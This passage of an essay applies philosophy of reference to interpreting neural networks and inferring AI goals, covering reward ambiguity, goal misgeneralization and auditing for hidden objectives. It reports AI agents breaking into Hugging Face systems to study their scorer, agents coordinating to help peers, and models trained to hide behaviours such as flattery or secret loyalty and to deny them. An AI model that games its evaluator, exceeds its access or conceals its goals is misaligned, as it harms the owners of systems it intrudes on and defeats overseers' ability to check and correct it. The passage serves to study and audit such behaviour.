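Donald Davidson agreed, and compared the choice to choosing a temperature scale. Water has a definite freezing point even though we can call it 0 or 32. He made the same point about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 record how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 record it equally well, because multiplying the first list by 15 and subtracting 32 keeps the options in order and the two gaps equal. Only what all the scales that fit equally well have in common is a fact about the person.

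Alternative reference schemes share the conditions under which sentences are true. Robert Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference* (not the Williams who wrote about language models), gives an example that works like Reynolds's scheme for London and Everest. "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth, and "runs" is true of the best friends of people who run. If no two people share a best friend, "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs. Davidson thought that reference only helps us state such conditions, so on his view this scheme gets nothing wrong.

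Requiring a theory to say, in those words, that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Asa runs might exclude the alternative interpretation, but we would face the same choice earlier, when deciding which regularity in speakers' usage to base the theory on. Speakers who accept the sentence when Asa runs also accept it when someone whose best friend is Beth runs, and Robert Williams points out that we would need a reason to base the theory on the first regularity rather than the second.

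Davidson's view also has the problem that the two schemes seem to contradict each other, since one says that "Asa" refers to Asa and the other says that it refers to Beth. Davidson answered that the schemes describe different languages, and that "English" names a cluster of languages. Robert Williams objects that English speakers do nothing that would make "Asa" refer to Asa in one of these languages and to Beth in another. He suggests that Davidson should have said that a reference scheme only has to be useful, not true, since two schemes can contradict each other and still be equally useful.

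### Numbers and points of spacetime

The no-fact view is more attractive in a case from mathematics. Benacerraf (1965), in *What Numbers Could Not Be*, imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their parents then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both boys identify 1 with the set whose only member is the empty set, but they use different rules to get to the next number.

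| | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| The number after *x* | The set of *x* and all the members of *x* | The set whose only member is *x* |
| Number of members in 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Is 3 a member of 17? | Yes | No |

The two boys in Benacerraf's example agree about every sum and about how to count marbles, but disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. When they ask people who learned arithmetic in the ordinary way, they get blank stares. Benacerraf argues that 3 cannot be both of the sets the boys identify it with, and that nothing in our use of numbers favours one over the other. He concludes that it is neither. Many philosophers have since treated a number as a position in a series, with no features beyond its relations to the other positions.

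This conclusion is still disputed. In *Breaking the Tie*, Avron and Grabmayr (2023) argue that mathematical practice gives us reasons to prefer the sets in Ernie's series. Gómez-Torrente (2015) argues that numbers are not positions in a structure either.

Benacerraf did not think that every series of the right form could serve as the numbers. He describes one that alternates between the code numbers of logically valid formulas and all the other positive whole numbers. This series is isomorphic to the ordinary numbers, since it has a first member, a second member and so on. But no procedure can always determine which of two members comes first, so we could not use the series to count.

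Physicists face a similar question about the points of spacetime. If we take a solution to the equations of general relativity and smoothly rearrange its points, carrying the distances and matter along with them, we get another solution. If the two solutions described different states of the world, the theory would not determine which one comes about. Caulton and Butterfield (2010), in *Symmetries and Paraparticles as a Motivation for Structuralism*, endorse the usual reply that both solutions describe the same state, and differ only because our system of description has more labels than it needs.

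Quantum mechanics fits this pattern less well. Oliver Pooley pointed out that exchanging two identical particles of any familiar kind leaves their state unchanged, just as an automorphism leaves a structure unchanged, so there is no second description to explain away. Caulton and Butterfield restore the comparison with general relativity by allowing paraparticles, whose states can change when we exchange them, but acknowledge that no known fundamental particle is a paraparticle.

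Neither example shows that permuted interpretations of a network are equivalent. In general relativity, the rearrangement applies to everything. If we rearranged the whole world in the same way, including the network, its training text and its users, we could accept that nothing had changed. But when we reassign the vector for "Lima" to a number, we change only what the vector is taken to represent and leave its causal connections as they were. Sets have no causal connections to anyone, which helps to explain why the boys' dispute seems empty.

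### Five dates and five prices

Critics of the no-fact view can reply that interpretations often differ over when a representation is accurate. Suppose a shop sells five laptops, and a network has a vector for each. The vectors lie along a line, ordered from the oldest laptop to the newest. The newer laptops also cost more.

| Laptop | Position of vector | Year | Original price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
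| V | 1 | 2019 | £200 | £200 |
| W | 2 | 2020 | £300 | £300 |
| X | 3 | 2021 | £400 | £400 |
| Y | 4 | 2022 | £500 | £500 |
| Z | 5 | 2023 | £600 | £250 |

At the original prices, the order of the vectors matches the order of the laptops by both year and price. The only automorphism of an order of five things is the identity, so both interpretations pair each vector with the same laptop. They differ only in whether a vector's position represents a year or a price.

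Now laptop Z's screen cracks, and the shop cuts the laptop's price to £250. The vectors still match the years perfectly, so Kendall's τ for the years stays at 1. But Z is now cheaper than W, X and Y, so the vectors' order no longer matches the price order for three of the ten pairs of laptops, and τ for the prices falls to (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. One of the vectors is therefore wrong if they represent current prices, but all of them are still right if they represent years.

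The years and prices here don't match in order, but there are still five of each, so the two sets remain isomorphic if we ignore order.

The price cut shows that the interpretations disagree, but not which is correct. To find out, we could retrain the network on records that include the new price. If Z's vector moves to a point between those of V and W, its position depends on price. We could also look at what the network is used for. If it is used to select spare parts by year, the price cut should not affect its success, but if it is used to show customers which laptop is cheaper, it will start to make mistakes.

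Someone who favours prices might say that the vectors represent the prices at the time of training, so a later cut does not make them wrong. This interpretation still differs from the one about years, but to see the difference we have to imagine a price change before training. If Z had already cost £250 when training began, vectors in the original order would have misrepresented the prices but not the years.

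On a third interpretation, the vectors represent each laptop's "year-price", which is £200 plus £100 for every year after 2019. The year-prices are the same as the original prices, but Z's year-price is still £600 after the cut because we calculate it from the year. Years and year-prices are related by a fixed formula, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are, so no change to the laptops could make the vectors accurate about years but not about year-prices.

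This suggests that two interpretations of the same vectors are genuine rivals if some possible change in the world would make the vectors accurate on one interpretation and inaccurate on the other. Two descriptions of a model's goal are rivals in a similar sense if they favour different actions in some situation. Interpretations can be rivals even if we have no evidence to choose between them.

What a representation is about can affect what we ought to do. In Ruyant's example, someone uses a map of Lisbon in Brussels. If the map is about Lisbon, it is accurate and the traveller needs a different one, but if it were about Brussels, it would need to be redrawn.

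Permuted interpretations often pass the test for the uninteresting reason that something they refer to might not have existed. Robert Williams notes that if Asa existed but Beth did not, Asa could run even though "Asa's best friend Beth" referred to nobody. The interpretations would then disagree about "Asa runs", much as Reynolds's would if Everest had never existed. But a critic can replace people with numbers, which presumably exist in every possible situation. The "latitude" of Lima's number always equals Lima's latitude, so the vector is accurate in the same situations whether it is interpreted as representing Lima or the number.

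### Whether a speaker's competence can decide

Two interpretations might give the same accuracy conditions in every situation but differ on what goes on inside the speaker. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the example of a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory states the truth conditions of each sentence separately, in a hundred axioms. Another has 21 axioms: one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them. Both theories give every sentence the same truth conditions.

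Suppose a speaker has a stroke and no longer understands the sentence "Fa". If she still understands the other 99 sentences, the list of a hundred axioms describes her better than the theory with 21 axioms. If she has also lost the 18 other sentences that contain "F" or "a", the theory with 21 axioms describes her better. Evans concluded that a theory's derivations should mirror the causal structure of the speaker's competence, a requirement that philosophers call the mirror constraint.

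The constraint counts against some of Quine's alternatives. Suppose "gavagai" refers to undetached rabbit parts and "blanco" is true of white things. Speakers should then say "blanco gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white leg, since the leg is a white rabbit part, but they say it only of white rabbits. Christopher Hookway proposed a repair in which "blanco" means "part of a white rabbit" next to "gavagai" and "white" everywhere else. The repaired theory predicts what people say, but it implies that they learn "blanco" twice. If someone who has learned the word from white cats and white paper understands "blanco gavagai" straight away, she probably has a single ability, not the two that Hookway's theory implies.

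Researchers can run similar tests on a network by disabling part of it and seeing which answers it loses. But these tests cannot exclude a permuted interpretation, because every axiom of the original theory has a counterpart in the permuted one. If damage to a network removes all its answers about Lima, those same answers are about Lima's number under the permuted theory. The mirror constraint helps us decide how to divide a network into parts, but not what the parts are about.

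Calvo Garzón uses the same weakness to defend Quine. On his alternative theory, "gavagai" refers to an undetached part that makes up 99% of a rabbit. A brown rabbit with one white leg has no white part that large, so the theory needs no special clause for "blanco" and is structurally as simple as the standard theory.

Crispin Wright rejected the mirror constraint but had another argument against Quine. He held that a theory's basic clauses should correspond to the concepts speakers have. To think of an undetached rabbit part, you need the concept of a rabbit, but you can think of rabbits without thinking of their undetached parts. Wright therefore preferred the standard theory, which explains what speakers say while crediting them with fewer concepts.

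Calvo Garzón replies that this depends on how the speaker's brain or network works. Jerry Fodor believed that people think in an inner language whose complex symbols contain simpler ones. If he was right, any thought about 99% of a rabbit contains the symbol for a rabbit, and Wright's argument succeeds. But a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word at a time, may not work like this. Jeff Elman trained one on 10,000 sentences to predict the next word. The pattern across its 70 hidden units for a word such as "boy" varied with the word's place in the sentence, so no fixed symbol for "boy" appeared in every sentence about boys.

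Calvo Garzón imagines giving such a network the phrases "white rabbit" and "white 99% undetached rabbit part". The word "rabbit" would produce a different pattern in each, so neither phrase's pattern would contain the other's. He concludes that psychological simplicity favours neither the standard theory nor his own.

This was a thought experiment, and its conclusion is stronger than Elman's results support, because two patterns can differ and still share a component. Calvo Garzón considers the objection that a cluster of similar patterns could function as a single symbol, and he accepts that a network with a separate unit for each concept would support Wright. Merullo and colleagues' later experiment on capital cities also gives the objection some support, since adding the same vector worked for many countries.

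Wright's argument also has a problem specific to vectors, because its principle may work for speakers who have concepts, but we cannot assume that it works for every internal state of a network. We need the word "latitude" to explain what a number's "latitude" is, but this is a fact about our vocabulary. A thermometer responds to the average energy of molecules without having the concept of a molecule. A vector could likewise represent something that takes us a long time to describe, without the network needing the concepts in our description.

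### Applying the test to the three kinds of alternative

Sometimes the alternative is the same domain relabelled by an automorphism. For example, a half-turn of the rectangle pairs vector *a* with city C and vector *c* with city A. If C moves two units east and the vectors stay the same, only distances involving C become wrong. The misplaced vector is then *c* under the original pairing and *a* under the half-turn. The choice between the pairings is therefore empirical, provided something besides the distances connects the vectors to the cities, such as names in the training text or deliveries to particular places.

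If a network adds modulo 113 and has no task outside its own input and output units, nothing in the world could make any of the 112 isomorphic labellings of those units wrong. The choice between labellings becomes empirical once someone connects the units to something outside the network, such as piles of marbles.

When the alternative is a different domain with ordinary relations of its own, the choice is empirical, as with years and prices. It is still empirical when the evidence lies outside the network, as with the two valleys that have identical maps. Moving a town in one valley would make the vectors wrong about that valley only. Places and texts about places are also rivals, because a guidebook can be mistaken, but researchers find them harder to separate.

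If a pushed-forward relation holds among the same items, as with year-prices, the choice is usually only one of scale. If we also change the items, as when numbers replace cities, the choice is still disputed. No experiment on the network's success could settle it, because a representation is accurate under one interpretation exactly when it is accurate under the other.

Davidson's followers can therefore say that the two interpretations describe the network equally well. A causal theorist will answer that only one of them is true, since Lima, unlike its number, affected the training text. Davidson's followers can accept this history but deny that it settles what the vector represents. Both sides can agree on how the network came to be as it is and what it will do next. The choice between cities and their numbers therefore makes no difference to someone who wants to predict or correct the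 network, whichever side is right.

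## Finding out what a model wants

Someone who wants to predict or correct a model needs to know its goal. Behaviour is evidence of that goal, but different goals can lead to the same behaviour, just as different targets can fit the same vectors. Some of these goals would never lead to different actions, so the choice between them is a matter of convention, like the choice of a temperature scale. Others would lead to different actions only in situations the model has not yet faced, and people who assume the wrong goal may discover their mistake too late to correct the model.

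### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a goal with a reward function *R*, which assigns a number *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) to each step in which an agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s*′. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximizes the expected return.

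If we multiply every reward by the same positive number, we multiply every return by it too, so optimal policies stay optimal. Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change with the same property. We give each state a number Φ(*s*), which must be zero wherever the task ends, and replace *R*₁ with

*R*₂(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*₁(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Along a route through states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the added terms sum to

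[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = −Φ(*s*₀)

because everything except −Φ(*s*₀) cancels. Every route from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of routes stays the same.

Suppose a robot can reach a customer by bridge or by ferry, and γ is 0.9. A delivery gives a reward of 10, and boarding the ferry gives −4. The return is 0.9 × 10 = 9 by bridge and −4 + 9 = 5 by ferry. If Φ is 20 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else, reaching the bridge gives 18 and delivering from it gives −10, so the robot seems to like bridges and dislike deliveries. But the return by bridge is still 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot can't gain by going back and forth, because turning back loses, after discounting, the 18 it got for arriving. It makes the same deliveries by the same route under both reward functions.

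Optimal behaviour leaves even more open than this, since raising the cost of the ferry from 4 to 400 would not change the robot's choice. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of evidence leave open when there is an unlimited amount of it. One surprising result is that people who sometimes make mistakes can reveal more about a reward function than people who never do. Suppose they compare two courses of events with returns *G*₁ and *G*₂, and prefer the second with probability

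exp(β*G*₂) / (exp(β*G*₁) + exp(β*G*₂))

where β measures how reliable they are. If β is 1 and they choose the second 73% of the time, its return is higher by 1. If they choose it 88% of the time, the difference is 2. Perfectly reliable choices would reveal only which return is higher. In practice we rarely know β, and doubling every return while halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is open again.

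Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result when we use it. It can become harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the sea is rough on half of all crossings, and one reward function gives 1 for taking the ferry in any weather and 2 for taking the bridge. A second function also gives 2 for the bridge, but it gives 101 for a rough ferry crossing and −99 for a calm one, which averages 1. The bridge scores higher on average under both functions. But in a winter when every crossing is rough, the ferry scores higher under the second function, by 101 to 2.

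If rewards can depend on where an action leads, it can be proved that a reward function that was equivalent in the old environment can give any action whose results have changed any expected value in the new one.

### Bad at winning or good at losing

These results assume that we know how an agent turns its goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about how an AI system could infer people's preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

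They call whatever turns a reward function into a policy a planner. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). It follows that

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*).

A perfect maximiser of *R* therefore acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −*R* in every environment. A planner that ignores its reward or looks only one step ahead could also explain an agent's behaviour. All four descriptions in this table fit a robot that always takes the bridge.

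| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses the route with the highest return | Rewards fast deliveries |
| Chooses the route with the lowest return | Penalises fast deliveries |
| Always takes the bridge, whatever the rewards | Zero for everything |
| Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the robot in fact does, 0 for anything else |

Choosing the simplest description does not reliably give us the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and its reward function. Reversing both adds only a few instructions, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a goal from its opposite. Descriptions like those in the last two rows are close to the shortest possible, because we can build them directly from the behaviour. A realistic description of a person is longer because it has to specify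 details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine.

The result depends on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the right description the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, which they call normative assumptions, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people often agree about each other's preferences, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

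Researchers who study a network can observe more than its behaviour. Suppose a chess program loses every game. It might be a poor player that tries to win or a good player that tries to lose, and we can't tell which from its results alone. If researchers find that it identifies the strongest move and then plays a different one, they have evidence that it is trying to lose. They could also improve its search for good moves and see whether it starts to win.

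Looking inside a network does not settle whether it maximizes a score or minimizes the negative of that score. If a network chooses the outcome with the highest score, we can reverse the sign of the score and of the weights that read it. The network will then choose the outcome with the lowest score, which is the same outcome as before, so this change is a parameter symmetry. The sign of the score is therefore a convention, as long as we also say how the network uses the score. The sign matters if someone copies the reversed score into a second system that always chooses the highest value, because that system would pursue the opposite of the original goal.

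### A coin at the end of the level

Other goals can be told apart as soon as the surroundings change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When it was elsewhere in later tests, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The agent still avoided obstacles well, but it acted as if its goal were to move right.

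Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's goal from its path τ by

P(*R* | τ) ∝ P(τ | *R*) P(*R*).

In every training level, reaching the coin and moving right required nearly the same path. P(τ | *R*) was therefore about equal for the two goals, so more training levels of the same kind would not have changed the odds between them. Moving the coin, like cutting the price of laptop Z in the earlier example, separated two quantities that had always gone together.

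Even when the coin is placed at random, the agent's success rate can be misleading about what it wants. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with random placement, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava, and it moved straight past coins that were not in its way.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents pursue it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins everywhere. Varying the position helped less in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent did better as the cheese's position varied more, but it kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite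 a large region.

Sometimes even the new situation leaves the intended goal unclear. In another maze, the agent trained on yellow lines and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the researchers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards had not distinguished the two.

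A mistaken belief could also explain the coin agent's behaviour. Perhaps it wanted the coin but did not recognise it in a new place. To decide, we would need evidence from inside the network about whether the agent detected the coin as it went past, and whether the detection influenced its movements.

### What a score inside the network is about

Suppose researchers find a direction in a coding model's activation space that seems to score possible answers. The further an answer's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to give that answer. They first have to change the activations and check that the model's choices change too, because a network can contain scores that do not guide its actions. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, for example, the critic, which estimated future rewards, was separate from the part that chose actions. The critic had learned to assign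 high value to a place in the level, while the part that chose actions had learned to move in a particular direction.

Suppose the coding model's score passes this test, and that the model learned from human feedback. Its raters wanted programs that work but approved programs that seemed to work, and the reward signal was a second network's prediction of their approval. The score could represent whether a program works, whether raters would approve it, or how much approval the second network would predict. These usually agree, so we can tell which one the score represents only by testing unusual programs where they differ.

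| Program | Works | Raters approve | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | Yes | Yes | High |
| Contains a bug that raters overlook | No | Yes | High |
| Correct, but looks wrong to raters | Yes | No | Low |
| Faulty, with long comments that mislead the second network | No | No | High |

Causal history alone does not select one column, because all three belong to the same causal chain. Fodor's asymmetric dependence test would favour the reward signal, for the same reason it favoured text over the village. Grounding does rule out quantities that had no influence on training, such as the approval of other raters who happen to have the same taste.

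The explanation for the score's success in training depends on how the raters worked. If they ran every program on a demanding set of tests, then programs earned approval because they worked, and we can reasonably say that the score is about working programs. If the raters only read the programs, then programs earned approval because they looked right. Auditors can investigate this by finding out what the raters did, without examining the network's internals.

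Naturalness is little help with the three columns, since each has a fairly short description. It does count against goals that resemble "grue", such as writing working programs until 2030 and faulty ones afterwards. That goal fits everything the model has done so far, but if we prefer natural goals, we ignore it. Ignoring it is sensible when nobody has tried to produce such a goal. But someone could train a model to behave differently after a certain date, just as Goodman could define a word that applies to grue things, so auditors who suspect deliberate tampering can't rely on naturalness.

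A high score for the program with the hidden bug is also ambiguous, because it could be an accurate score for approval or a mistaken score for whether the program works. To tell which, researchers could add a note describing the bug to the input, and vary whether the note also says that the raters will see the bug. If the score falls in both cases, it probably tracks whether the program works. If it falls only when the note says the raters will see the bug, approval is the better hypothesis. A similar note about the second network's bias toward long comments would test whether the score tracks the reward signal.

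### Agents that studied their scorer

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about this distinction in much more capable systems. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

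Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they believed that the scorer would check both their answer and how they had reached it. OpenAI had not implemented the second check. The agents were therefore guided by the score as they imagined it, which differed from both the real score and what the people who set the tasks wanted.

But wanting a high score doesn't fully explain what the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, and agents often cited helping their peers as a reason for joining the attack. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to take such a risk, although some of those that did believed they had already lost any chance of passing.

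METR had good access for an outside investigation. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their conclusion about motives also relies heavily on what the agents under investigation wrote, which is useful evidence only to the extent that it reflects the processes that produced their actions. The investigation did not cover how training had led to this behaviour, so it cannot establish whether the agents had a lasting interest in scorers or acquired one from the tasks in front of them.

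### Whether models have desires

So far we have used "want" loosely. Goldstein and Levinstein ask what it would take for a language model to have desires in the full sense, and compare two philosophical answers. According to interpretationism, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has the desires and beliefs that best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals.

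Interpretationists face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because they attribute beliefs and desires together. An observer can often keep a desire fixed and change the beliefs to fit the behaviour, as when we suppose that the coin agent wanted a coin it failed to recognise. If two such descriptions explain all of a system's possible behaviour equally well, an interpretationist can accept that there is no further fact about which is right. This is plausible for a maximiser of *R* and a minimiser of −*R*, but harder to accept for the chess program, where the two descriptions suggest different internal processes.

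Representationalists such as Fodor and Dretske also require a desire to be an internal state with the right content and the right role in producing action. The coding model's score might qualify, but only after we have settled what it represents. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier to investigate on this view, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal states while the behavioural evidence is still limited.

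David Chalmers has argued that interpretability research should aim to identify attitudes such as beliefs and desires, not only the concepts active in a system. This matters for audits because a direction that responds to approval might encode that a rater has approved, encode a prediction that she will, or steer the model toward answers she would approve. Only the last of these resembles a desire for approval.

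Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious objection to attributing desires to language models. Small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and the goals of today's agents come largely from their users' instructions. A patchwork of tendencies from several stages of training might describe such a system better than a single set of goals. They suggest two replies but reach no firm conclusion. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another to write a poem. Or the varied behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

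The two replies lead to different audits. If each conversation has its own agent, auditors have to find out which prompts produce which goals, and a good result in one setting is little evidence about another. If there is one underlying goal, they should look for an internal state that plays the same role in every setting. Changing that state should change how the model plays chess, writes poetry and programs.

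### Searching for behaviour that someone has hidden

One way to test auditing methods is to hide something in a model and see whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for an objective that its trainers had concealed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and an automated auditor.

Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing it. Many of the models then disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They used examples of good answers for half of the models and examples of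 both good and bad answers for the rest, which worked better.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, with or without extra tools, then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. Another language model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The auditor ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

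| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation and steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and records from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Conversation and many prepared openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Conversation and many samples of the model writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many samples of the model continuing plain text | 58.0% |

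In the last three rows, a second language model generated a large and varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with ordinary conversation. The overall rates also combine behaviours with different results. With Petri's records, the auditor detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 without them, but detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

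Tools that read or changed activations helped less than the best prompts. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, they made almost no difference. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. This was partly because the auditor sometimes failed to use helpful evidence or could not tell it from noise. These results fit the doubts of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), whose survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, says it is unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms are good enough to deal with crucial failures that behavioural tests also miss.

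The difference between documents and conversations matters for judging whether an audit succeeded. With the best tool, the auditor was right in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents. But those models had read thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, and the tool may have recovered such a description without finding what makes the model act. The same problem arises with places and text about places. A model whose goal developed by accident may contain no description to recover.

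Audits of this kind also depend on the researchers already knowing the answer. They know which behaviour is hidden in each model because they put it there, just as Gurnee and Tegmark knew which vector came from which place name. The auditor always makes ten guesses, so its success rate does not measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits rather than goals, so an auditor can correctly report that a model flatters people without knowing whether the model scores flattery itself, the approval it earns, or something else that flattery tends to produce.

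### What auditors can claim

If auditors test a model in *n* situations and find no failures, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate *q*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *q* is more than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 successful tests, they can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 situations of the same kind. The coin agent could have passed 3,000 tests with the coin at the right-hand end, and this limit would have been correct for those levels, but it would not have applied to levels with the coin in the middle.

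Auditors can make stronger claims when they compare particular goals. They might report that, in 480 of 500 cases where the coding model had to choose between a program that worked and one that would win approval, it chose the one that worked, and that changing the internal score reversed its choices. This would be good evidence against approval as the model's goal in cases like those. Someone who still thinks the model wants approval would have to explain the results, perhaps by suggesting that the model recognised the cases as tests, and auditors could then check that explanation.

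No finite set of tests can uniquely identify a model's goal, because some other goal will match the model's choices in every test and differ elsewhere. That other goal need not be contrived if someone had a reason to install it. One successful description of the model's internal algorithm does not exclude others either. Access to the training data and the raters' instructions can shorten the list of plausible goals, because it shows which quantities could have shaped the model and which of them ever varied separately in training. For the coin agent, looking at the training levels would have shown that nothing in them distinguished wanting the coin from wanting to go right.
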